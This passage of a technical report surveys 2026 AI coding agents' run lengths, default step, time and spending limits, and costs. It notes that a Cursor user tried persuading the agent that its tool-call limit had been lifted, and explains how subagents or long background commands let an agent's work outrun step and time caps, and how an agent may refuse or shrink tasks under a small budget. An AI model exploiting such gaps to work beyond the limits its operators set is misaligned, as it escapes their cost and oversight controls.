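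A figure based on one run in a thousand may also be a poor guide to ordinary users. Heavy users start more runs, so they influence the figure more, and a few people with unusual projects could shift it. Its decline after January, when many newcomers arrived, suggests that it depends on who is using the product. Following the same users over time would help separate changes in their habits from changes in the user base.

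The very short median doesn't show that agents have unused ability either. Someone who asks what a function does and gets the answer in 20 seconds has no reason to let the agent continue. Ability would go unused only if people split up, interrupted or avoided jobs that the agent could have completed alone.

Some overhang is still likely. People appear to allow more automatic approval as they gain experience, so newcomers are probably more cautious than they need to be. But the study measured how long people let Claude work, so its data can't show how large the overhang is, or how many extra hours would have been useful if people had let it continue.

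### Newer figures

OpenAI's June 2026 study, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, reports total daily runtime per user. Codex worked 2.5 hours a day for the median OpenAI employee who used it and 71 hours a day at the 99th percentile, according to Vaughan's (2026) article of the same title. These totals add up the work of agents running in parallel, so they don't show how long a single run lasts.

The study also reports growth in large requests. In May, 25.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and 80.6% had made one of more than 30 minutes (Virtualization Review, 2026). Johnston and colleagues found that the share with an eight-hour request had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. A user needs only one such request to be counted, so the figures don't show how common large requests are. They also measure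 how long a person would need for the task, not how long the agent ran.

Claude Code's switch to auto mode could have changed run lengths from August 2026, but Anthropic published no run times when it announced the switch. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight.

Auto mode could lengthen or shorten measured run times. It lets an agent continue when nobody is there to approve a command, which should lengthen some runs. But in data such as TraceLab's, runs include the time a user takes to approve a command, so removing the prompt would shorten other runs. The change may also have been small for many people, since by June 62% of users had at some point turned off either all prompts or prompts for commands in Claude Code.

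The SWE-chat data continue into September, after the switch to auto mode on 14 August. Baumann and colleagues report that the median run length stayed fairly stable throughout, as did the rates of questions and interruptions, while the length of the longest runs fluctuated. They didn't compare runs before and after the switch, and some of their users may have kept manual approval. This is therefore only weak evidence that auto mode left the typical run unchanged, and it doesn't show whether auto mode made the longest runs longer.

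## What step and time limits do agent products set by default?

As of November 2026, neither Claude Code nor Cursor limits the number of steps in a run unless the user asks for a limit. Cursor used to stop its agent after ten tool calls. Some developer kits for building agents still have low default step limits, so a job that finishes in one kit may stop halfway in another.

Most runs are too short for step or time limits to affect them. In TraceLab, a university dataset of Claude Code and Codex use, a cap of ten steps would have stopped more than 10% of runs, while a cap of 100 steps would have stopped less than 1%.

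### What the limits count

A step cap usually counts passes through the agent's loop. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, handing the conversation to another agent also starts a new pass in the company's developer kit, the Agents SDK. The run stops if the number of passes exceeds a setting called max_turns.

Other products count different things. Cursor's old limit applied to tool calls, and one step can contain several. LangChain's kit LangGraph treats a program as a network of components and counts "supersteps", rounds in which one or more components run. In the forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, the developer nirgi asked whether LangGraph's limit counted model calls, and another user pointed to the source code, where it counts supersteps.

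These methods give different totals for the same work. In Anthropic's auth.ts bug fix, for example, Claude replied four times and made two tool calls in each of the second and third replies.

| Unit | Where it applies | Total for the bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the loop | Claude Agent SDK, OpenAI Agents SDK | 4 |
| Tool calls | Cursor, before it removed the limit | 5 |
| Supersteps | LangGraph | 7 |

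The LangGraph total is based on a simple agent that uses one superstep to call the model and another to run its tools. A limit of 25 supersteps then allows about 12 rounds of tool use and a final answer. A limit of ten in OpenAI's kit allows nine rounds and a final answer.

Some time limits count all elapsed time, including waiting, while idle timeouts count only the time since the last sign of activity. Cloudflare's 24-hour limit on background subagents appears to be the first kind, since the company calls it "absolute". If so, a subagent that waits 23 hours for a build to finish would have an hour left to use the result.

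Claude Code has both types, but they apply to single operations. Anthropic's *Environment variables* gives these defaults as of September 2026:

- A shell command has two minutes, unless the model asks for more. It can ask for up to ten.
- A request to the model has ten minutes.
- A tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools, can be silent for five minutes if Claude Code reaches it over a network. A tool running as a program on the user's own machine can be silent for 30.

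Each progress message from an MCP tool resets its idle timer, so a tool that reports regularly can run longer, up to a separate overall limit. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.212 Major Updates* (2026), Claude Code now also moves MCP calls that take more than two minutes to the background. The tool keeps running while the agent is free to do other work.

Limits on single operations don't limit the length of the whole run. With a ten-minute limit per command, an agent could run a thousand commands in a row, each just under the limit, and work for almost a week.

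### How the defaults have changed

| Product | What it limits | Earlier default | Latest default | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and its Agent SDK | Steps per run | None in Claude Code (2025) | None (November 2026) | Absent |
| Cursor | Tool calls | 10 (December 2024) | None (November 2026) | Raised, then removed |
| Claude Code | Web searches per session | 200 (July 2026) | 200 (September 2026) | Unchanged |
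| Claude Code | Subagents started per session | 200 (July 2026) | None (August 2026) | Removed |
| Claude Code | Layers of subagents | 5 (June 2026) | 3 (September 2026) | Lowered |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Steps per run | 10 (November 2025) | No number in OpenAI's guide (February 2026) | Unclear |
| LangGraph | Supersteps per run | 25 (October 2025) | 25 (July 2026) | Apparently unchanged |
| Cloudflare Agents SDK | Elapsed time of a background subagent | Feature did not exist | 24 hours (June 2026) | New |
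| Cloudflare Workflows | Saved steps of a program | 1,024 (before March 2026) | 10,000 (March 2026) | Raised |

#### Cursor

Cursor's early agent stopped after ten tool calls "since it is an experimental feature", according to an error message a user quoted in the forum thread *Get rid of agent limit*. The thread list in *Default stop the agent after 10 tool calls* (2024) shows a discussion of the ten-call stop dated 10 December 2024 and one of a 25-call stop dated 15 January 2025.

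Some Cursor users wanted unlimited calls, while others accepted that a limit prevents infinite loops but wanted to set it themselves. One user kept telling the agent that the limit had been lifted and that it should never stop, apparently without success. Cursor's software enforced the limit regardless of what the model decided, so persuading the model couldn't remove it.

As of September 2025, Cursor's *Tools* page listed a limit of 25 tool calls per session, after which the user could press "Continue" for more. Each press counted as another request from the user's plan, so a job with 200 tool calls took seven presses and eight requests.

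A reply in *Increase the 25 tool calls limit*, apparently from Cursor's staff, explained that subscribers on the new Pro pricing had a limit of 200 tool calls because additional calls now used more of their monthly allowance. Team customers and those on the old Pro plan kept the limit of 25. Team customers could buy 25 more calls at any time, so their limit controlled how often they had to agree to pay but did not cap the total amount of work. By November 2026, Cursor had no limit on the number of tool calls in a task.

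#### Claude Code

As of November 2026, Claude Code had no step limit by default. Users could set one only for non-interactive runs, according to Anthropic's *CLI reference*. The *Getting started* page already listed this optional setting in 2025. Anthropic's Agent SDK also had no default limit on steps or spending at that time in 2026, according to the *Agent SDK reference*.

No limit applies unless the developer sets one. Anthropic considers an unlimited loop fine for well-defined tasks, but calls setting a budget "a good default for production agents", meaning agents that real customers or business processes depend on.

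Claude Code added caps of 200 web searches and 200 new subagents per session in a release that Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) dates to the week of 13 July. Classmethod reported that the search cap was meant to stop runaway loops, in which an agent keeps searching without making progress.

The cap on new subagents lasted about three weeks. Anthropic (2026) removed it in the week of 3 August so that long sessions could keep starting them. A session that runs for days can legitimately need more than 200 subagents, so a cumulative count is a poor way to detect a loop. Anthropic kept limits on how many subagents can run at once (20 by default) and how many layers they can form.

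The layer limit matters because subagents can start subagents of their own. If every agent starts b others and there are d layers below the main agent, the total number of subagents is

b + b² + … + b^d.

When Anthropic (2026) introduced nested subagents in June, it limited them to five layers "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". By early August it had lowered the default to one layer and then raised it to three. If each agent starts five subagents, one layer allows 5 subagents in total, three layers allow 155 and five layers allow 3,905. The limit of 20 subagents at once would still make most of the 155 wait or prevent agents from starting them.

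Users can change both limits and the search cap but can't turn any of them off. The search cap has no maximum, though, so a user could set it to a million.

#### Developer kits

OpenAI's Agents SDK stopped agents after ten steps by default in November 2025, according to Tessl's *Core agents*, a third-party copy of the SDK's reference documentation. Ten steps is low for a coding agent, but most of the business agents surveyed by Pan and colleagues were designed to take no more than that.

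LangGraph's default recursion limit is 25, according to an error message that UK59 posted in October 2025 in *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?*. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* page still described 25 as the LangGraph default in July 2026, but that page documents a related setting, so it is weaker evidence than LangGraph's own documentation would be. A developer can override the default for a single agent, and a line of source code quoted in *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)* shows that a company can also change it for a whole deployment.

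Strands Agents, an open-source kit from Amazon, has no limit unless the developer sets one, according to its *strands.types.agent* page. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, lets customers set a maximum of 1 to 100 passes through the agent's loop. It introduced this setting on 2 December 2025 to control costs and running time and prevent infinite loops, according to its *Agents release notes* (2025).

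### Safety limits and infrastructure limits

LangGraph's step limit is meant to prevent infinite loops, according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* page. Developers who expect a longer job are supposed to raise the limit, and LangChain's example raises it to 1,000.

Cloudflare limits background subagents to 24 hours for a related reason, to "keep abandoned runs from holding a concurrency slot forever". Anthropic's kit lets developers decide whether a run needs a limit, while Cloudflare's limit applies even if they forget to set one. Twenty-four hours is still much longer than everyday coding runs usually take, since 99.9% of them ended within about an hour and a half in the data that cover such long runs.

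Other limits come from the computers and services on which an agent runs, and apply equally to programs that don't use AI. According to Cloudflare's *Limits* page, last updated in August 2026, agents inherit many of their limits from Workers, the company's general service for running customers' programs. GitHub's Copilot coding agent runs inside GitHub Actions, the service that customers use to build and test software, so the maximum length of a build job also limits how long the agent can work.

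A change in an infrastructure limit does not necessarily mean that a company has changed how much freedom it gives its agents. In March 2026, Cloudflare raised the default Workflows limit for paying customers from 1,024 steps to 10,000 and set a new maximum of 25,000 (*Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance*, 2026). A Workflows step is a part of a program whose result Cloudflare can save. It might contain one database update, one call to a model or an agent's entire run.

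Developers could already get around Cloudflare's old step limit by having one workflow start others, so it did little to restrict the total amount of work. Cloudflare raised the limit tenfold partly to spare them that complication. The increase therefore doesn't mean that Cloudflare expects agents to take ten times as many steps.

Cloudflare limits how long each program that an agent writes can run. In June 2026 it doubled the default limit from 30 to 60 seconds, so a program that calls several slow tools can now finish when it would previously have timed out. The limit does not restrict the length of the agent's whole run.

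### What happens when an agent reaches a limit

The least disruptive limits block an action but let the run continue. After its 200th web search, Claude gets a notice to continue with the information it already has instead of more results, and it can then write its answer. Claude Code won't start a new subagent when 20 are already running, but the main agent keeps working and can try again later.

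Cursor's limit paused the run until the user responded. In versions before 0.46, users resumed by typing "continue", and later versions had a button for it, according to *How to Continue When 25 Tool Call Limit is Reached*. The pause helps people catch mistakes only if they check the agent's work before resuming.

When an agent built with Anthropic's kit reaches its step cap, the run ends with an error called error_max_turns and no final answer. The error includes a session ID, which the developer can use to resume with the full conversation, including the files the agent read and the actions it took. The step count restarts with the next message, so a cap of 50 limits each run to 50 steps but doesn't limit the total for the session.

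A run can end with a step-limit error even when the task is finished, because the final reply counts as a step although it calls no tools. If the developer had allowed three steps for the auth.ts bug fix, Claude would have corrected the code and seen all the tests pass in the third step, but the run would have ended with an error before Claude could report the result. A script that restarts after every such error would repeat finished work.

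OpenAI's kit raises an exception, which ends the program unless the developer has written code to handle it. A developer in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* complained of losing the output even though the agent seemed to have done some of the work. Catching the exception and trying one more round produced the same error. OpenAI lets developers supply a substitute answer, such as a message asking the user to narrow the request. The user then learns what happened, but the unfinished work isn't recovered.

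nirgi had a similar problem with LangGraph and wanted to stop the agent shortly before the limit, because the error seemed to discard its partial answer. Any actions the agent has already taken are unaffected. If it sent 30 of 100 emails before the error, those 30 people have received them, and a fresh run could write to them again.

Strands Agents avoids part of this problem by comparing the totals with the limits only at the start of each pass through the loop. Every tool that the model has already requested finishes first, so the conversation record has no requests without results. According to Strands Agents, developers can call the agent again with a higher limit or a different prompt. However, a slow tool can keep the run going well after the agent has reached a limit.

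An infrastructure limit, such as a build service's cap on how long a machine can run, may interrupt an agent halfway through editing a file or updating a database. The work survives only if the agent or its harness has saved it elsewhere, as with the checkpoints that Cloudflare recommends.

### Why counting steps isn't enough

A step cap is good at stopping an agent that keeps repeating a short action. If a test fails for a reason the agent can't fix, such as a missing password, the agent may run it repeatedly. Each attempt is quick and cheap, so the agent could continue for a long time before reaching a time or spending limit. A step count also doesn't depend on how busy the vendor's servers are, which makes the result easier to reproduce.

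A step limit counts useful and wasted steps alike. A cap of 25 stops an agent that still needs to read a 26th file, as well as one that has run the same failing test 25 times. The count also depends on how the model groups its requests. Claude can ask for several files in one reply, and Claude Code reads up to ten at the same time by default. One model might therefore read ten files in one step, while another might take ten steps to do the same work.

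Subagents can make the step count meaningless as a measure of total work. Suppose a developer limits the main agent to ten steps and asks it to check a large program for security problems. In its first step, it starts 20 subagents, the most that Claude Code runs at once by default. Each takes 50 steps at 30 seconds a step, so together they take 1,000 steps in 25 minutes. In its second step, the main agent reads their reports and answers, having used only two of its ten steps.

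| | Main agent | Subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2 | 1,000 |
| Active time | Perhaps a minute | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Elapsed time | About 26 minutes | 25 minutes |

The main agent has used a fifth of its step allowance, but the whole job has taken about a hundred times as many steps as the developer allowed. A half-hour time limit wouldn't have stopped it either, because the subagents worked in parallel. Anthropic's spending limit includes subagents' spending, so it would track this job more closely.

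A single command can have the same effect without any subagents. An agent might use one step to start a program that trains a model on rented computers for 12 hours. The command returns within seconds, so it stays within the two-minute limit on shell commands, and the agent can report that training has begun and end its run. The training and the rental charges then continue after every limit on the agent has stopped applying. A limit on spending for the agent's own AI model wouldn't include the rental charges.

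The number of steps is an even worse measure of how much harm an agent can do. An agent could read files for 80 steps without changing anything, or it could delete a company's customer database in its first step, which even a one-step limit would allow. To prevent the deletion, the developer has to restrict what the agent can do, for example by giving it a copy of the database or read-only access.

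## How do spending limits work, and are they on by default?

Developers who use Anthropic's or Docker's agent software can cap what a job spends, but neither company sets a cap by default. Claude subscriptions do limit use by default, every week and, on most plans, every five hours. An agent on a pay-as-you-go account may be limited only by the money in the account.

| Kind of limit | Who sets it | What it counts | What happens at the limit | On by default? |
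|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory token budget | Developer | New tokens the model reads and writes during a run | The model should already have finished, but nothing stops it | No |
| Enforced cap on a run or session | Developer | Money, tokens or working time | The software pauses or ends the run | No |
| Subscription usage window | Vendor | All use of the vendor's products on that account | The vendor refuses requests until the window resets | Yes |
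| Monthly cap on an account or organisation | Subscriber or administrator | Money, usually for use beyond the plan | The vendor refuses requests until the next month or a higher cap | Depends on the account |

### Advisory token budgets

An advisory budget is a target that the model can see but can exceed. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains how developers can give Claude one for a whole run. Anthropic's servers insert a countdown of Claude's remaining tokens into the conversation, so that Claude can pace its work and report its findings before the tokens run out. The developer's own program can't see the countdown.

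In Anthropic's example, Claude has 100,000 tokens and a command line to audit a project for security problems. It first checks the project's dependencies for known flaws, searches the code for a risky function, and then writes a report.

| Step | What the budget counts | Tokens counted | Tokens left | Tokens sent to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 for reasoning and the first command | 5,000 | 95,000 | About 20 |
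| 2 | 2,800 for the first command's results, 4,000 for reasoning and the second command | 6,800 | 88,200 | About 7,800 |
| 3 | 1,200 for the second command's results, 6,000 for the report | 7,200 | 81,000 | About 13,000 |
| Whole run | | 19,000 | 81,000 | About 20,800 |

The 5,000 tokens that Claude wrote in step 1 go back to it in steps 2 and 3 with the rest of the conversation, but the budget counts them only in step 1, so the countdown measures new work. If resent text counted every time, the same command would use far more of the budget late in a run than early on, and Claude couldn't tell from the countdown how much more work it could do.

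However, this makes the budget a poor guide to the bill. In the example, Claude wrote 15,000 tokens and read about 20,800, for a total of almost 36,000. The gap grows with the length of the run. In the earlier twenty-step example, the model read over a million tokens but would have used only 100,000 of a task budget.

Developers can also tell Claude how much of the budget remains. If a program resends the full history and also lowers the remaining figure itself, the countdown falls too fast and Claude wraps up early. Changing the figure at every step also interferes with caching. Anthropic therefore recommends setting the budget once, unless the program itself compacts the conversation into a summary. In that case, the server has no record of how much of the budget Claude used before the summary, so the program has to pass on the remaining amount, or the countdown restarts from the full total.

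#### Why the limit is advisory

Claude may go over its budget when stopping halfway through an action would do more damage than finishing it. For example, a project might not work if Claude renamed a function in only six of the ten files that use it.

For a hard cap, Anthropic suggests also setting max_tokens, which cuts off a reply at a fixed length. But max_tokens applies to each request and doesn't limit the number of requests. Anthropic's sample code sets a task budget of 64,000 tokens and a max_tokens of 128,000, so a single reply could reach twice the budget, and fifty such replies could reach 6.4 million tokens. A developer who needs a firm limit on the whole job has to count tokens in the program that runs the loop, or use an enforced budget.

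#### When the budget is too small

If the budget is clearly too small, Claude may decline the task, do a much smaller version of it, or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic's example is a budget of 20,000 tokens, the smallest it accepts, for a coding job of several hours. Declining can be sensible, since half of a large code change may be worse than none. But Claude has to estimate how much work a task needs before it has seen much of the project. The security audit would have barely fitted into 20,000 tokens, but Claude could not have predicted that at the start.

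A refusal caused by a small budget is hard to diagnose because it can look like a refusal for some other reason. When developers see unexpected refusals, Anthropic advises raising the budget before changing anything else.

Anthropic recommends choosing a budget by first running typical tasks without one, then starting from the 99th percentile of tokens used per task. Because most agent runs are short, a budget chosen this way mainly affects unusually long ones.

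Task budgets are off by default. As of June 2026 they were an optional beta feature on four Claude models, and neither Claude Code nor Claude Cowork supported them.

### Enforced caps on a run or session

Software can enforce a budget without the model's cooperation. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates this on Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for developers. The agent is told to write a brief on companies that sell tools for monitoring software, and to keep researching until it is confident that the brief is complete. Its instructions don't limit the number of sources or mention a budget.

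Avilla deliberately set the cap too low, at $0.10. The agent made 11 tool calls in 13.7 seconds of active time, and the session then paused with $0.12 spent and none of the brief written. The cost exceeded the cap because the service checks the total between requests to the model and lets the request that goes over the cap finish.

Avilla then tried to lower the cap to one cent, but the service rejected this because a cap must be higher than what the session has already spent. After Avilla raised it to $5.00, the agent continued from where it had stopped, without a new message. It made dozens more searches, read pages, wrote the brief and finished at a total cost of $1.83.

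The pause kept the agent's files and conversation. If the service had ended the session instead, Avilla would have paid twelve cents for 11 tool calls and received nothing. The session went two cents over its ten-cent cap, an overshoot of 20%, but the same amount over a $5.00 cap would be only 0.4%. Avilla advises developers to allow a margin of one request, though a session with many subagents might need more if several requests are under way when the total reaches the cap.

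#### What the session budget counts

The service adds up the cost of the main agent and all its subagents at Anthropic's public prices. A customer with a 20% discount would therefore hit a $5.00 cap after paying about $4.00.

Avilla describes the total as the cost of the model's tokens, while Anthropic's *Session budgets* says the service prices everything the session consumes. The demonstration suggests that Anthropic's broader description is right, or that cached text made up much of the cost. When the session paused, it had recorded 471 input and 606 output tokens. If those tokens accounted for the full twelve cents, their price would be more than $100 per million.

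#### No second chance to set one

A session created without a budget has no spending cap, and a developer can't add one later, even if the session is costing too much. Removing a budget is also permanent.

Developers can reduce the risk of forgetting to set a budget by putting one on a deployment, which applies it to each session it starts. This doesn't limit the number of sessions. If a schedule starts one every hour with a $5.00 budget, the agents can spend $120 a day without any session exceeding its budget. Avilla therefore recommends using session budgets alongside organisation-wide limits.

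The service can also notify another program when a session reaches its budget, and that program can either raise the budget or leave it unchanged. This means no one has to watch every run, but if the program always raised the budget, the cap would not limit spending.

#### Docker's shared budgets

Docker makes software for running agents. Its *Budget* describes limits on the money, tokens and working time a run can use. Developers can set any combination of these limits, but a run has no budget by default.

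Subagents share a budget with the agent that started them. If each had its own $0.50 budget, an agent could raise the maximum total from $0.50 to $10.50 by starting 20 subagents. Developers can create separate budgets for agents that need them and set an overall limit. Spending accumulates across a session, so sending another message doesn't reset the budget.

Docker's time limit counts only the time agents spend working, so idle time doesn't use it up. If it adds together the time of agents working in parallel, as the description suggests, 20 subagents running at once would reach a 30-minute limit in about a minute and a half. A limit on elapsed time would let them work for the full 30 minutes.

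Docker's token limit counts input and output together. If the input includes the history resent at each step, Anthropic's security audit would use about 36,000 tokens of a Docker budget instead of 19,000. The same limit may therefore not allow an agent the same amount of work in Docker's product as in Anthropic's.

When a session reaches any of these limits, Docker ends the run and shows which limit was reached and how much was used. It doesn't offer to continue, so the developer has to edit the configuration file to allow more. When the work was worthwhile, this takes longer than Anthropic's pause, but it prevents a user from extending the run with an absent-minded click.

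Docker checks its limits between steps, so it can't interrupt a model reply or tool call that has already started. If a command runs for an hour, a ten-minute time limit stops the agent only after the command finishes.

#### Budgets that depend on an estimate

A limit in dollars works only if the software can calculate what each request costs. Anthropic won't create a session with a budget if the session could use a model that has no public price. Docker lets such a model run but counts its cost as zero. It displays a warning, but a developer who misses it may believe a $5.00 cap is limiting spending when none of the spending counts towards it. Developers can avoid this by entering the price themselves or by limiting tokens as well.

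Claude Code also has an optional dollar limit based on estimated cost. According to Anthropic, the program calculates this estimate on the user's machine from token counts and public prices, or the organisation's own rates if an administrator has entered them. The actual bill can therefore differ from the figure that stops the run.

### Subscription usage windows

Subscription allowances cover a whole account rather than a single run. Claude's Pro and Max plans have a five-hour allowance and a weekly one, and every Claude product on the account draws on both. A long chat in the morning can therefore leave less for a coding agent in the afternoon.

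Anthropic says the five-hour period begins with the user's first message, and the allowance resets in full when the period ends. The weekly allowance resets at a fixed time that Anthropic assigns to each account. How quickly a user uses up either allowance depends on the model, the length of the conversation, the features used and the effort setting, which controls how thoroughly Claude works. Anthropic doesn't publish the allowance in tokens, according to ccclub's *Claude Code limits, explained* (2026), a page by the makers of a usage tracker.

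An agent can use up the allowance for a five-hour window before the window ends. If a subscriber starts an agent at 9:00 and it uses up the allowance by 10:30, Claude Code refuses further requests until 14:00. A job that needs three such allowances would run from 9:00 to 10:30, from 14:00 to 15:30 and from 19:00 to 20:30, provided the agent resumes promptly each time. That is four and a half hours of work spread over eleven and a half hours. Four agents working at once, each at the same rate, would use up each allowance in about 23 minutes.

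The five-hour and weekly windows run at the same time. Anthropic warns that a burst of activity, such as a job with many subagents, can use up the weekly allowance before the five-hour window resets. The five-hour reset then doesn't restore access, and the user may be blocked for days.

Some limits apply to only one family of models. A user who reaches one can continue by switching to another family, but the new model has to read the whole conversation without a cache. The general five-hour and weekly limits still apply after switching.

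As of December 2026, Anthropic says verified accounts on Ultra, its highest individual plan, no longer have the shorter window but still have weekly limits. ccclub dates the change to 1 November.

#### Waiting for the reset

Claude Code can now wait in an open session and resume an interrupted task shortly after the usage limit resets. Anthropic's *Week 33 · August 10–14, 2026* (2026) describes a new checkbox for this in the desktop app, shown when a user reaches the five-hour limit but not the weekly limit.

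With automatic resumption, the five-hour limit adds to a run's elapsed time but doesn't end the run.

#### The allowance for wrapping up

In September 2026 Anthropic added a small allowance that lets Claude Code reach a stopping point when the five-hour limit interrupts its work. Without it, the agent might stop partway through an edit and leave code that doesn't run. Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology site, dates the announcement to 25 September.

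When Claude Code reaches the limit, it displays a message saying so and that it is wrapping up. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with your Pro, Max, or Ultra plan* explains that the agent may then finish the step in progress. The extra work counts towards the weekly limit, so users get some of that week's allowance early but no more use in total. Only a reply that Claude has already started can be finished this way, so users can't send new messages.

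Pro subscribers get this allowance once a week, while Max subscribers can get it every time they reach the five-hour limit. Diario TI adds that the Team plan's Premium seats get the same terms as Max, and that Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many tokens or minutes the allowance covers. Anthropic was still introducing the feature gradually when it wrote its help page.

It's unclear whether the feature solves the same problem at the weekly limit. Diario TI found a February 2026 complaint from a user who had run out of weekly allowance, and whose agent had stopped before it could save its state or note what work remained. The new feature can't draw on a weekly allowance that is already empty. Progress notes that the agent writes throughout a job are still safer, because they exist before any limit interrupts it.

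### Monthly caps

Anthropic's subscribers can pay to continue after they reach the limit for a usage window by using "usage credits", which are billed at Anthropic's standard developer prices. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, users have to turn these credits on, so by default a subscriber's agent can't spend more than the price of the plan.

With credits turned on, the five-hour window would no longer stop the agent in the example above at 10:30. Its next request would go through at pay-as-you-go prices, and it would continue until it finished, the user's monthly cap blocked it or the balance ran out. The screen may still briefly show a warning that the user is approaching the limit, even though the agent is about to start spending credits.

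The protection then depends on two further settings. Anthropic lets users set a monthly cap or select "unlimited", and turn on automatic credit purchases for when their balance gets low. Without a cap, the agent can spend only the credits the user has already bought, unless automatic purchases are on, in which case an agent that gets stuck overnight can keep spending until someone notices.

#### Organisations

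An owner of a company's Claude account decides whether employees can use credits. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans*, Team customers pay in advance, while Enterprise customers with a fixed allowance per seat pay at the end of the month. Owners can cap the whole organisation's spending or leave it unlimited. Enterprise owners can also set a cap for each type of seat, and many owners can cap individual members' spending.

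An employee who reaches a cap can't use Claude, Claude Code or Claude Cowork until the next billing period starts or an owner raises the cap, unless they still have some of the plan's own allowance or get a new one at the next reset. The organisation may still pay slightly more than the cap, because Anthropic checks the total before it accepts a request but calculates the request's cost afterwards. Avilla's ten-cent session cost twelve cents for the same reason.

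Some Enterprise customers have no included allowance and pay for every token. A spending cap matters more for them, because no usage window slows an agent down before it reaches the cap.

Work that Claude does in Slack channels has a separate monthly limit. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* explains that this work draws on the organisation's balance rather than any employee's seat. Individual channels can have limits too, so an agent in one channel may stop while the organisation still has money left.

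A monthly cap protects a company's budget better than it protects individual jobs. One agent stuck in a loop could spend the whole month's money on the first day and block everyone else for the rest of the month. An agent that started a sensible job late in the month could stop halfway because other people had already spent the money. Companies can avoid both problems by giving each run its own, smaller cap.

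#### Pay-as-you-go accounts

Developers can also use Claude Code with an API key, a code that charges their use to a pay-as-you-go account. Anthropic's *Models, usage, and limits in Claude Code* says this arrangement has "no hard stop", so the developer pays for whatever the agent uses.

That is the default, but an organisation can still run out of prepaid credits, and Anthropic's list of Claude Code error messages includes one for this case. A prepaid balance therefore works as a limit unless the organisation has turned on automatic top-ups. Administrators can also cap each workspace, a division of the account, so that one project can't use up the whole balance.

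Companies that send their employees' requests through a Claude apps gateway, a server they control, can also set caps there. If the gateway can't read its spending records, it refuses requests as a precaution, which may interrupt useful work. Docker's software instead allows requests when a model has no price, so an agent may spend more than the developer intended.

### How the defaults compare

The table covers the latest settings for Claude, Codex and Docker. "None" means that the limit doesn't apply unless someone sets it.

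| Product | Limit | Default | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models through the API | Advisory task budget | None | June 2026 |
| Claude Managed Agents | Enforced session budget | None, and impossible to add later | July 2026 |
| Claude Agent SDK | Spending per run | None | November 2026 |
| Docker's agent software | Money, tokens or working time per session | None | 2026 |
| Claude Pro and Max | Five-hour and weekly allowances | On | Late 2026 |
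| Claude Ultra, verified accounts | Weekly allowance | On | November 2026 |
| Claude usage credits for individuals | Spending beyond the plan | Not allowed until the user turns it on | Late 2026 |
| Codex | Five-hour allowance | On | August 2026 |
| Codex | Budget for a goal | Optional | 2026 |

OpenAI's Codex also limits a user's overall work by default, but a budget for a single goal is optional. Notebookcheck reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had restored the five-hour overall limit.

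The unit a product charges by affects whether a spending cap limits the length of a run or only the number of runs. In 2025 Cognition sold Devin's work in "agent compute units", which combined machine time and model use. One unit paid for roughly 15 minutes of active work, so a cap of eight units allowed about two hours. From July 2025, GitHub charged one "premium request" for each session of its Copilot coding agent, however long the session lasted, so a cap on premium requests limited how many sessions a customer could start but not how long each one ran.

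Cursor's old limit of 25 tool calls combined the two approaches, since a longer run used up more of the requests in the user's plan. In mid-2025, Replit, whose agent builds applications from written descriptions, switched from charging a fixed price for each saved stage of work to charging based on effort. Under the new system, a spending cap also limits how much the agent can do on one large request.

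## What does a long run cost, and does it deliver more?

Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code at companies at about $13 per developer for each day of use, or $150 to $250 a month. For 90% of users, the cost stays below $30 a day. A single long run can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, because it involves more work and each step late in the run costs more than the same step would at the start.

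### Why later steps cost more

At each step, the agent rereads the session so far, mostly from a cache. OpenAI charges a tenth of its usual input price for cached text, according to *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, an analysis by the software company Relux Works of its own Codex use. GPT‑6 Astra's list price in September was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). At a tenth of the input price, cached text costs $1 per million tokens.

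Suppose that each step adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation, as in the earlier example, and that the model writes 1,000 of them. The model's first reading of the 5,000 tokens costs 5 cents, and writing the 1,000 costs another 5 cents. Rereading adds half a cent for every earlier step. In dollars, a run of n steps costs

0.10 × n + 0.005 × n(n − 1) / 2.

| Steps | New input and output | Cached rereading | Total | Average per step |
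|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.00 | $0.23 | $1.23 | $0.12 |
| 20 | $2.00 | $0.95 | $2.95 | $0.15 |
| 40 | $4.00 | $3.90 | $7.90 | $0.20 |
| 80 | $8.00 | $15.80 | $23.80 | $0.30 |
| 160 | $16.00 | $63.60 | $79.60 | $0.50 |

After about 40 steps, rereading costs more than everything else combined. Going from 80 steps to 160 makes the run 3.3 times as expensive. Without a cache, the 160-step run would cost about $650.

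Compaction slows the growth in cost. If the harness reduced the conversation to almost nothing every 40 steps, 160 steps would cost about four times the $7.90 for 40 steps, or $32, plus the cost of the summaries. Most runs are too short for this to matter, since the median run in TraceLab had about two steps. But short runs in the same session share a conversation, so later ones can cost more than the first.

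Rereading is a large part of the bill even in a small session. The sample session in Anthropic's documentation used a Sonnet model and cost 55 cents. Slides from UT Austin give Sonnet's list price in autumn 2026 as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At a tenth of that input price, the 940,000 tokens read from the cache cost 28 cents, about half the total, while the text Claude wrote cost 8 cents.

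The cache works only while the earlier part of the conversation stays the same. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* warns that changing the model or the effort level partway through can break the cache. At the Fable price, the next step in a 400,000-token conversation would then cost about $4 in input instead of 40 cents. Command output also adds to the cost because it stays in the conversation. If a test prints a 20,000-token log at step 5 of an 80-step run, the model rereads the log 75 times, which adds $1.50 at the cached price. Anthropic suggests making such commands print less or having a subagent run them.

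### Asana's two-week migration

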